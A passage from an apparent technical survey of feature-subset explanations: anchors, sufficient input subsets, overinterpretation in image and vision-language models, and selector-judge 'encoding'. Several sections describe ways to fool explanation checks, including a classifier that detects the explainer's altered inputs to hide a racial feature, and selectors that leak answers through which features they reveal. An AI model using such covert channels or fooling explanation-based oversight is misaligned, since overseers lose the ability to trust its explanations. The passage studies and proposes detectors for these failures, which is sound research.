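| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

This test is much stricter than the one anchors are meant to pass, since a rule with 95% precision is expected to have exceptions. Some of the counterexamples may also be combinations of features that never occur, but others are ordinary inputs. In a small animal dataset, the anchor for a pit viper was that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. The toad in the same dataset also fits that description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

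A fairer test is to count the exceptions. In the same year, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, estimated how many there are for small neural networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. Such a network can be written as a logical formula, which lets a program approximately count the inputs that meet an anchor and the share of them that keep the output, called the anchor's precision. They did this for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The stated precision averaged about 0.99, but the counted precision differed from it by an average of 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for re-arrest and 0.34 for income. When they counted only inputs that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original, the differences were 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

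Some of this gap arises because the count gives equal weight to every combination of features, including implausible ones such as a widowed teenager with a doctorate, while the anchor program copies from real rows. On real test rows, Ribeiro and colleagues had found average precisions between 93.4% and 99.7% for nine pairings of dataset and classifier, with only two below 95%. So the stated precision was roughly right for new data of the same kind, but often far too high for arbitrary inputs. An overseer who suspects that someone has chosen or constructed the input needs the precision for arbitrary inputs. All of these tests used small models from 2018 and 2019, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current systems.

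### Classifiers that recognise the sampler

The owner of a classifier can also exploit the gap between real and altered inputs to hide what the classifier relies on. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes an attack by Slack and co-authors on LIME and on SHAP, a method that divides credit for an output among the features. In one example, a classifier predicts which US communities have a high rate of violent crime, and it relies on the share of the population that is white. The attacker adds a detector trained to tell real inputs from the altered ones that the explanation program generates. Real communities still get the biased prediction, but altered inputs go to a harmless rule that uses an unrelated feature, so the explanation names that feature as the most important.

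Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of this attack on anchors, and Baniecki and Biecek's table of published attacks doesn't list them as a target. But anchors also depend on running the classifier on artificial inputs, and the "UNK" token makes those inputs easy to detect. Suppose a classifier rates an intact review positive if the restaurant is on a list of paying customers, but rates any text containing "UNK" positive if the word "great" occurs. For a positive review that contains "great" once, the rule "great" has a precision of 1, while the restaurant's name, like any other single word, scores about 1/2. The search would return "great" as the anchor, though the word has no influence on how the classifier treats real reviews. An exact method wouldn't accept this rule, because the completions it considers include intact reviews of restaurants that haven't paid.

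Some defences try to make the altered inputs harder to recognise, and others try to detect the change in behaviour. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) reports that more realistic samples make LIME and SHAP much harder to fool. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a program that detects the attack and recovers the features the classifier really uses. The program needs realistic inputs, which can be expensive to collect, and it doesn't handle an owner who cheats only occasionally. *SHLIME* (2025) continues this work for LIME and SHAP.

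### The cost of finding small subsets

Sampling makes it easy to estimate the precision of a given subset, but finding the smallest subset with enough precision is much harder. Blanc, Lange and Tan cite a 2021 result by Wäldchen and co-authors that deciding whether some k features of an input keep the output with an error of at most ε is NP^PP-complete. The NP part corresponds to the search over subsets, and the PP part to counting whether enough completions keep the output. NP^PP contains Σ2P, the class that came up for exact subsets, so allowing exceptions doesn't make the worst case easier.

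The other result is that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. For d = 784 and α = 0.1, the factor is about 400.

One way around this is to restrict the classifier. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) computes such subsets on an ordinary laptop for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some graph-based classifiers. Blanc, Lange and Tan allow any classifier, but they let their algorithm fail on at most a fraction δ of inputs and judge subset size against the classifier's average certificate complexity, which is the size of the smallest exact certificate averaged over all inputs. On the remaining inputs, the algorithm returns a subset with error at most ε whose size is polynomial in that average, 1/ε and 1/δ. The size bound doesn't depend on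 d, although the running time does.

The algorithm relies on a decision tree that approximates f. Such a tree tests one feature at a time, so the features on the branch that x follows fix the tree's output. The whole tree may be too large to build, but the algorithm computes only that branch. At each step it adds the feature that does most to keep the output stable when the other features change at random. A theorem by Smyth, which relates certificate size to tree depth, ensures that a short branch is enough.

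The tree may disagree with f on at most εδ/2 of inputs, which is 0.25% for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. At most 5% of inputs can then lie on branches where the disagreement exceeds 5%, since otherwise the total would exceed 0.25%. The tree gives the wrong output for at most another 0.25%. For the remaining inputs, nearly 95% of the total, the branch is a valid subset. The algorithm checks each result by sampling and returns nothing if the check fails.

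The proof assumes that every feature is 0 or 1 and that all inputs are equally likely, though Blanc, Lange and Tan say that parts of the approach extend further. The second assumption is severe for images. A random pattern of 784 black and white pixels looks like static, and handwritten digits are a tiny share of all patterns, so the 10% of inputs on which the algorithm may fail could include every handwritten digit.

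## Confident predictions from pixels that people cannot read

For photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, exact certificates needed about 300 of the 1,024 pixels, even when the hidden pixels were allowed to change only slightly. Masking, which tests only one way of filling in the hidden pixels, gives much smaller subsets. About 25 pixels are often enough for a network to predict the class with 99% confidence. To a person, those pixels look like specks on a blank background. The network may be using real cues that people miss, or it may be giving arbitrary answers to images unlike any in its training data.

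### Backward selection

In *What made you do this?*, Carter and colleagues call such a subset a sufficient input subset. Write f(x_S) for the classifier's confidence in a chosen class when the features in S have their true values and every other feature has its average value in the dataset. S is sufficient at a threshold τ if

f(x_S) ≥ τ.

S should also be minimal, and the definition applies only if the classifier's confidence on the whole input is at least τ. The definition concerns the classifier's output under one filler, not the true class.

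The program finds such a subset by backward selection. It starts with the whole input, tries masking each feature in turn, and permanently masks the one whose removal leaves the confidence highest. It repeats this with the remaining features until all are masked. Then it restores the features in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

The program keeps masking pixels after the confidence first drops below τ, because the confidence can recover. Suppose τ is 0.9 and an image has four pixels. The confidence is 0.97 with all four visible, then 0.93, 0.86 and 0.92 as the program masks three of them one at a time. Stopping at the first value below 0.9 would give a subset of three pixels, but the last pixel is enough by itself. Revealing another true pixel never invalidates an exact certificate, but under masking it can push the confidence back below τ.

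Removing any single feature from the final subset would drop the confidence below τ. At each step the program masked the feature whose loss lowered the confidence least, so if masking that feature took the confidence below τ, masking any other would have lowered it at least as far. A smaller sufficient subset may still exist elsewhere in the input. The program can look for more subsets by masking the first one and repeating the search on the remaining features, until the confidence on those features is below τ. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for a network to predict a high aroma rating.

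With τ = 0.7, many of the subsets for MNIST digits made sense to people. One network's subsets for the digit 4 were mostly short connected strokes, while a simpler network's were spread over the whole digit. The two networks performed about equally well, but a subset that was sufficient for one was usually insufficient for the other.

Backward selection needs about p²/2 runs of the classifier for p features, or roughly half a million for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 4 billion for a 299 × 299 pixel photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, by Carter and colleagues, therefore introduces a faster version based on gradients. A single gradient calculation estimates how masking each pixel would change the confidence. The program masks the 100 pixels that seem to matter least, recalculates and repeats,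 which takes about 900 gradient calculations for an ImageNet photograph. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and masking a pixel is a large change. But the program measures the classifier's confidence on the subset it returns, so the subset does reach the threshold, though it may be larger than necessary.

### Five per cent of a photograph

The main experiments in *Overinterpretation* used three networks with mid-2010s architectures and CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as ships and birds. At a 99% confidence threshold, the subsets averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image. For most of the tests, Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of each image that backward selection removed last, about 51 pixels, and masked the rest.

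One of the networks, ResNet20, classified 92.5% of the test images correctly when given the full images, and also when given only the selected 5% of each image's pixels. Its confidence in the predicted class was on average 0.035 higher on the selected pixels than on the full images. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing.

The program chose pixels that preserve the network's own prediction, right or wrong, so a successful search necessarily reproduces the network's accuracy. The matching scores of 92.5% therefore show that 51 pixels are nearly always enough for the search to succeed, but not that those pixels contain any information about the true class.

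Four volunteers then tried to classify 100 of the images. All were images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence.

| Pixels on show | Mean human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |
| all (from earlier work) | about 94% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did slightly better by using colour, since blue pixels hint at a ship, a bird or an aeroplane. The study is small, and the volunteers had no practice with masked images. They misclassified almost a third of the images even when they saw half the pixels, so part of their difficulty was probably in reading scattered pixels in general. Still, people clearly couldn't see what the networks were responding to when only 5% of the pixels were shown.

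Poorly calibrated confidence explains some of this. Neural networks' confidence tends to exceed their accuracy, and a standard correction makes the 99% threshold harder to reach. After the correction, ResNet20's subsets grew from 2.4% of the image to 2.9%, and those of a second network, ResNet18, grew from 2.5% to 3.5%. Subsets for the third, VGG16, grew to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached the threshold. All of these subsets are far smaller than those in which people could recognise much.

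The subsets were also of little use to other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached 25.8%, while ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. If someone revealed these pixels as evidence of a ship, the network used to select them would classify them as a ship, but they would be of little use to most other judges, even one with the same design and trained on the same data.

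For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used Inception v3 and a threshold of 90%. The subsets averaged 9.1% of the image, ranging from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. They tended to lie along the borders of the photographs, away from the object. For a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, which a person might also use as a clue. For a traffic light, they were in the sky, which is poor evidence of a traffic light.

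The border pixels are sufficient for the network's output, but other subsets are too, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network relies on borders. The position of the pixels depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version also produced subsets full of edge pixels, whereas the one-at-a-time version had produced a different pattern for the same network. ResNet20's subsets had clustered along the bottom edge only because of how the program broke ties. When it broke them at random, the pixels moved towards the centre.

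### Questions reduced to one word

Similar results had already appeared for text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same, a method they called input reduction. It needs no filler because the remaining words are joined together.

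In one example, a paragraph describes how John Jacob Astor gave Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The model was asked what Tesla spent the money on. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Reduced questions about paragraphs and about pictures both had an average of 2.3 words left. Feng and colleagues gave people 200 examples from each task that the model had answered correctly. People's scores fell from 80.6% on the original paragraph questions to 31.7% on the reduced ones, and from 76.1% to 40.6% on the picture questions. When asked to choose between a reduced question and an equally short one made by removing random words, people had no strong preference.

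These models still had the whole paragraph or picture, so the answer to "did" may have been a reasonable guess at what anyone would ask. That explanation is less convincing for another example, in which the paragraph says where each of two football teams practised and the question asks about the Broncos. The program removed "Broncos" first, which made the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence stayed around 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about a meaningless input.

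They then gave the models extra training that rewarded uncertainty on reduced inputs. The reduced questions about paragraphs grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and those about pictures grew from 2.3 to 2.9, while accuracy on normal questions barely changed. So at least some of the original confidence came from how the models had been trained, not from one word holding enough information.

### What a network does with missing pixels

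The main objection to *Overinterpretation* is that a photograph with 95% of its pixels masked is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may mean very little. More generally, almost every method that tests a feature's importance has to represent the feature's absence, and image networks have no natural way to do that.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), a ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network of the same type, trained on photographs masked in this way, reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the useful information, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on masked photographs.

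The filler that replaces hidden pixels can also resemble an object. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 began to predict "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze". Those labels make some sense for an image full of black squares, but they have nothing to do with the flatworm in the original photograph. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the network's wrong predictions were mostly unrelated to its original one. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours, the regions it picked as important for the ResNet agreed across colours hardly more than random choices would.

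Vision transformers, a newer type of network, can avoid the need for filler. They process an image as a set of separate patches, so a program can leave some out. Jain and colleagues found that when large parts of an image were missing, a small vision transformer often gave the same answer as before, and otherwise tended to give a related one. Training a ResNet on images with half of the patches masked also removed much of the bias.

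Black patches usually push a network away from the right class, so their effect alone doesn't explain why 51 selected pixels keep the answer the same. But backward selection tries half a million masks for each image and keeps those that the network responds to most strongly. It could find patterns of specks and filler that produce high confidence in "ship", much as Nguyen and colleagues' search found static that a network classified as digits. The pixels in Carter and colleagues' subsets all come from the original image, but the search determines the pattern of gaps between them.

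Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, ask what determines a model's output on such inputs. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation program hides a word by replacing it with a special "mask" symbol. The symbol never appeared in the training data for this task, so the model's output depends largely on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers used to start training. Hase and colleagues argue that, for a given trained model, hiding the word certainly caused the change in confidence. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and this one partly reflects those arbitrary factors.

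They address this by adding inputs to the training data that have most of their words hidden but keep their original labels. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. They then tested the objection directly by searching for sufficient subsets in both ordinary models and models trained this way, and comparing how much confidence was lost. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the subsets that a simple random search found for ordinary models raised confidence by 1.5 points. For models trained with hidden words, the best subsets lowered it by 15.4 points. Small subsets had looked sufficient on SNLI largely because the inputs were unfamiliar to the ordinary models. The difference was small on the other datasets in the comparison, so the objection has to be checked case by case.

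The method of hiding words also matters. Hase and colleagues compared five methods and found that ordinary models lost the least accuracy when the network either ignored the hidden words or received the mask symbol in their place. Replacing the words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more. For models trained with hidden words, the methods gave almost the same results.

### Training new networks on the subsets

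Carter and colleagues answer the objection by retraining, so that masked images are normal inputs for the networks. They kept only 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 training and test image and masked the rest, then trained new networks on the masked training images and tested them on the masked test images. They did the same for ImageNet with 10% of the pixels.

| Images used for both training and testing | CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | ImageNet, Inception v3 |
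|---|---|---|
| whole | 92.5% | 77.2% |
| selected pixels only | 92.5% | 71.4% |
| random pixels only | 50.3% | 64.5% |

The scores for random pixels are the cleanest evidence that a few pixels can contain real cues to the class, because nobody chose those pixels with the class in mind. Given 51 of them, a network correctly classifies half of the CIFAR-10 test images, five times the rate of guessing. People would presumably find the random pixels no easier to read than the selected ones.

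The 92.5% accuracy on selected pixels rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the first network's confidence was an accident unrelated to the true class. What remains visible in the masked images, including the positions of the pixels, predicts the class of new images. But some of the cues may not have been in the photographs, since the selection itself may leak the first network's prediction. A possible sign of this is that a ResNet20 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.9%, above the 92.5% it reached on whole images and almost exactly the ResNet18's own accuracy. It is hard to see how hiding 95% of a photograph could help a network unless the choice of pixels carried extra information.

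For ImageNet, accuracy was only 7 points higher with the selected pixels than with random ones, and slightly lower when a prediction counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses (83.7% against 85.4%). A tenth of a photograph's pixels is still thousands of pixels, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a random tenth gives a coarse view of the whole scene. The ImageNet result is therefore mostly evidence that photographs contain a lot of redundant information. Carter and colleagues call the ImageNet subsets unreadable too, but they showed their volunteers only CIFAR-10 images.

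Retraining also reveals little about what the original network was doing, because the new network may use different features. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) make this point in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* about a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed. In that test, a method for ranking pixels scores well if a network retrained without its top-ranked pixels does badly. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each bird photograph in one dataset. The retrained network scored 62.0% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 5.3% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither way of choosing pixels used any information about a network, so the difference came entirely from how the removed pixels were arranged. They also found that blurring a map of important pixels improved its score on the test in at least 74 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network.

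### Subset size as a warning sign

If tiny subsets are a sign of bad reasoning, they should be more common when the classifier is wrong. Carter and colleagues found that, at every confidence threshold, the subsets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images were smaller on average than those for correctly classified ones. The networks were less confident on the misclassified images, which should have made the subsets larger, so confidence doesn't explain the difference.

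Later work found the opposite. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, searched for small sufficient subsets in 15 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers with over a billion parameters. For all 15, the subsets were larger when the classifier was wrong. For a large ConvNeXt network, they averaged 12.2% of the image for wrong answers and 7.5% for right ones. Wu and colleagues' exact certificates for digits had shown the same pattern. The methods differ in several ways. Perhaps most importantly, Kelly and colleagues required only that the top class stay the same, at any confidence, while Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence. Without a study that varies one thing at a time, a judge shouldn't treat either a small or a large subset as a sign of error.

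The 2025 study confirms that small subsets aren't limited to old networks. The average size ranged from about 25% of the image for Inception networks, the oldest type in the comparison, to 5% for one of the largest ConvNeXt networks. The newer networks were also more accurate, so a small subset evidently doesn't mean a poor classifier. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the large models may be overfitting, but also that small subsets may show how well a network handles masked images. They cite earlier tests in which subsets from their search program nearly always overlapped the object that people had outlined, unlike the border pixels in *Overinterpretation*. This is further evidence that the location of the pixels depends on the search method. Nearly all of their masked images were also unlike the training data, and they didn't retrain the networks.

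Carter and colleagues tried two remedies. The first averaged the predictions of several networks. Five ResNet18 networks together scored 96.1% on CIFAR-10, against 95.2% for one, and had larger sufficient subsets. This fits the finding that pixels sufficient for one network are usually not sufficient for the others. The second remedy, input dropout, masked a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on normal images by a percentage point but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with added noise, blur and other damage. It also made the subsets larger.

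In both cases Carter and colleagues took larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people did better with more pixels, but they didn't ask people to classify the new subsets. An ensemble's subset could be larger just because it combines an unreadable pattern for each member. The better accuracy on damaged images is firmer evidence that dropout helped, though it may have helped for reasons other than reducing overinterpretation.

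### Answers without the picture or the question

Many current systems are vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Researchers can test these models on partial inputs without any filler by leaving out the image, so that the revealed subset is only the text of the question.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images but never supplied the images. On average the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When asked about non-existent medical scans, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed serious conditions such as heart attacks and skin cancer. These results show only that the models were confident. Without an image there is no true class, so the descriptions can't reflect any cue to it.

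A second experiment used six standard benchmarks, where the answers can be scored. Without the images, four models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. Random guessing accounts for some of this. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without, or 71% of its original accuracy. Random guessing would have scored 20%, or about a third of its original accuracy. Since 44% is more than twice the guessing score, the text contains usable cues, or the models had seen some of the questions in training, as benchmarks of this kind are public. Asadi and colleagues consider both explanations likely.

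Their third experiment is much harder to explain by memorization. They took a small text-only language model, released a year before a large set of chest X-ray questions called ReXVQA, and trained it on that benchmark's public questions and answers without the X-rays. On a private set of test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is the same kind of evidence as retraining a network on a few pixels, except that nobody used a model's predictions to choose which part of each test question to show. The cues are real, but they come from how people or programs wrote the questions and would be useless for reading a patient's X-ray.

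*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports the same for language models that see neither the question nor any image. A model trained on the answer options alone scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. Using language models to write the incorrect options for new benchmarks seems to be making this worse. But a model doesn't necessarily use every cue available to it. Without special training, one small model, Qwen3-4B, scored only 23% on another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, when it saw just the options. A model that also sees the question may not need the shortcut.

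The size of the effect varies widely between tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that removing the images hardly changed scores on some tasks and lowered them by up to 60 percentage points on others. On one multiple-choice task, Gemma4-31B got every answer right without images because the task's layout revealed the answers. On the benchmark described in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, openly available models correctly answered 40–69% of the basic questions with the image and only 5–9% without it.

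Hiding part of an image gives results that are harder to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted a random three quarters of the image patches before two models' language components could use them, then tested whether the models could tell which objects were in the picture. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. The models might have been guessing from the question, or the remaining quarter of the patches may have been enough to show the object, as with the random pixels in ImageNet.

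Even a model that gives the same answer with and without an image may have used the image when it was available. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison as a proxy, since an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. Filtering a benchmark can also give misleading scores. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The filtered score therefore understates the model's ability to use images, and Asadi and colleagues warn against reading such scores as absolute measures.

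Training can reduce this unfounded confidence, as it did for Feng and colleagues' reduced questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested ten models on questions paired with a blank image or the wrong one. Depending on the model, they answered as if they had the right image 45% to 88% of the time before the extra training and 3% to 18% afterwards. The trained models no longer invented details for blank images. The remaining failures came from real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question. The trained models also refused to answer some questions paired with the right image.

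## How the choice of features can give away the answer

Suppose a selector reveals only the top-left pixel of every cat photograph and only the bottom-right pixel of every dog photograph. All these pixels are the same grey background, so their values carry no information about the animal. But a judge trained on the selector's choices learns to score 100% by answering "cat" when the visible pixel is at the top left and "dog" when it is at the bottom right.

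The judge reads the selector's answer from the pixel's position. If the selector mistakes a cat for a dog, so does the judge, and if the selector swapped the two positions, the judge would get every photograph wrong. Anyone who didn't know the code would see a grey pixel and have to guess.

A code like this needs very few features. One revealed pixel in an MNIST digit can be in any of 784 positions, more than enough to identify one of ten digits. Four pixels can form about 16 billion different subsets, enough to convey both the class and a fairly exact confidence. Training can produce such a code without anyone planning it, whenever it rewards a selector and a judge for succeeding together.

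### Models that extract and then classify

The problem first appeared in models that researchers had designed to be transparent. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. One network, the selector, picks a few words from the review, and the other, the judge, predicts the reviewer's rating from those words alone. Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

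(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ1 × (words selected) + λ2 × (times the selection starts or stops).

The last two terms of the formula favour short extracts made of whole phrases. For ratings of a beer's appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. This is encouraging, but the formula doesn't require that a person be able to tell the rating from the selected words.

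Words the judge never sees can still affect its prediction, because the selector reads the entire review and any word in it can affect what the selector shows. Supporters of this design argue that the hidden words can't have influenced the prediction, since the judge never sees them. Later papers call this "certification of exclusion", but it is true only of the judge considered apart from the selector.

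In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe the extreme case, in which a selector shows the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The extract is as short as possible and the judge is always right. They call such solutions degenerate, and they found signs of one when they trained Lei and colleagues' model to classify reviews of appearance as positive or negative. The model tended to pick colour words. From a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it chose "dark-brown/black color". Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector had assigned some colours to each class. If so, the code worked poorly on new reviews, where the model was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

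Clearer evidence comes from another experiment, in which they built a selector that first predicts the class from the whole review and then picks about eight words. The judge reached 87.0% accuracy with those words, almost the same as with the full text (87.1%). But a separate network that saw only the remaining words reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the words removed were random. The selected words therefore seem to have held less useful information than random ones, and the judge was probably relying on a code in the selector's choice of words.

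Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that training a selector and judge together rewards giving away the answer through the choice of features. Suppose the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each revealed feature carries a penalty. Then the pair's best strategy reveals at most one feature per input. They also tested several programs on MNIST, comparing each program's own judge with EVAL-X, a second judge they had trained on random subsets of the pixels.

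| Program | Accuracy of its own judge | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X revealed a single pixel per digit. EVAL-X did hardly better than guessing from that pixel. This test is partly unfair to EVAL-X, since about half of the pixels were visible in each of its training images, but one pixel's value contains too little information about a digit to give 96% accuracy. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own program, also uses a judge that learns from random subsets.

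### A definition of encoding

These examples are easy to recognise because the revealed features are absurd. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition that also covers cases where the features look sensible. Let v be a set of features and a their values. A selector is encoding if, for some v and a that it reveals with positive probability,

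P(class | the selector reveals v with values a) ≠ P(class | v has values a).

The left side is what someone who knows the selector's habits can infer, and the right side is what can be inferred from the values alone. For the grey pixels, the left side is 1, and the right side is 1/2 if cats and dogs are equally common. The class can be either the true class or a classifier's output.

Whether a selector is encoding doesn't depend on its motives. In the earlier example f = (x1 AND x2) OR x3, a judge who saw x1 = 1 gave f = 1 a probability of 3/4, but only 1/2 when the judge knew that the selector was arguing for f = 1. That selector was encoding, though it hadn't arranged a code with anyone. A selector that always reveals the same features is never encoding. A selector that reveals only subsets passing the every-completion test isn't encoding anything about the classifier's output either, because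 the revealed values already determine that output.

Puli and colleagues also give a subtler example with three fair coin flips, a, b and c. The class equals a 90% of the time when c = 1, and equals b 90% of the time when c = 0. The selector reveals a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never reveals c. Someone who knows this rule and sees a = 1 can be 90% sure that the class is 1. Knowing only that a = 1 would justify 70% confidence, because half of the time the class depends on b. The revealed coin is relevant to the class, but the selector used the hidden value of c to choose it.

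Jethani and colleagues describe a realistic example. A blood test for troponin shows whether a patient with chest pain has a heart injury. If the result is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector that shows only the relevant image leaves out the troponin result, even though that result determines which image is relevant.

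Language models can do the same when people ask them which words mattered. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, a 2024 model, short reviews with one adjective describing the writer's day and another describing a film. A second sentence sometimes told the reader to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the model for the review's sentiment about the film and for all the words it based its answer on. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the second sentence, which determined which adjective that was. This was one prompt on an artificial task, so it's weak evidence about newer models.

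### Which scores detect it

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if no encoding selector can get the best possible score. A strong detector also ranks every non-encoding selector above every encoding one.

ROAR, Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test, isn't even a weak detector. It gives a selector a good score when a classifier retrained without the selected features does badly. In the coin example, the selector takes away the one coin that matters, leaving the new classifier with c and an irrelevant coin. The classifier can only guess, so the encoding selector gets a perfect score. FRESH, in the form that Puli and colleagues analyse, deletes the selected features instead of masking them and fails for the same reason.

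EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding. A selector gets the best possible score only if the revealed values alone predict the class as well as the whole input does, in which case the choice of features adds nothing. But that score may be unattainable if the selector can reveal only one feature. In the coin example, a judge trained on random subsets predicts 1 with 70% confidence when given a = 1, but it is right 90% of the time because the selector always reveals the coin that matters. A selector that always reveals a is not encoding, yet the judge is then right only 70% of the time.

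In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness on film reviews. They built each extract from words associated with the class the model had predicted. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy and failed to flag the extracts. For example, an extract from "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great" could show only "terrible", which describes the day.

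Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, is a strong detector in theory. It is the EVAL-X score minus a penalty for how much the choice of subset reveals about the class beyond what the values of its features reveal. They tested it on pictures with two animals on the right and a colour on the left that determines which animal to classify.

| What the selector reveals | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
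|---|---|---|---|---|
| the colour and the animal that counts | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| only the animal that counts | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| a patch whose position signals the class | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Higher scores are better in every column, and only STRIPE-X gives both encoding selectors the lowest scores. Its guarantee holds only if the penalty is large enough, but a large penalty magnifies any error in estimating what the choice reveals. The estimate also requires many examples of the selector's choices, so a judge who faces a single claim from an unfamiliar selector can't compute it.

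### Spurious correlations in clean data

Removing misleading cues from a dataset, such as the text on the horse photographs, doesn't prevent encoding. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain how a selector can create a correlation that isn't in the data. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but early in training the selector happens to show them slightly more often for positive ones. The judge learns to treat a visible full stop as a sign of a positive review. Because the selector is rewarded when the judge is right, it then learns to show full stops from positive reviews even more often. In one example, which Liu and colleagues admit they picked for effect, the selector showed only a full stop from a positive review.

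Liu and colleagues tested this idea on reviews of a beer's aroma. A selector with no incentive to help the judge picked 10% of each text more or less at random. A judge trained on these extracts reached about 95% accuracy, while a judge trained on full texts scored about 58% on the same extracts. They conclude that the extracts contained little sentiment and that the judge trained on them had learned meaningless patterns.

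The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge didn't match it on the validation reviews. The judge had probably memorised accidental patterns in its training extracts rather than learned a code that works on new reviews. The 58% may also be too low, since that judge was trained on full texts rather than fragments. Yu and colleagues trained a judge on random tenths of reviews about appearance, and it scored 65.7%.

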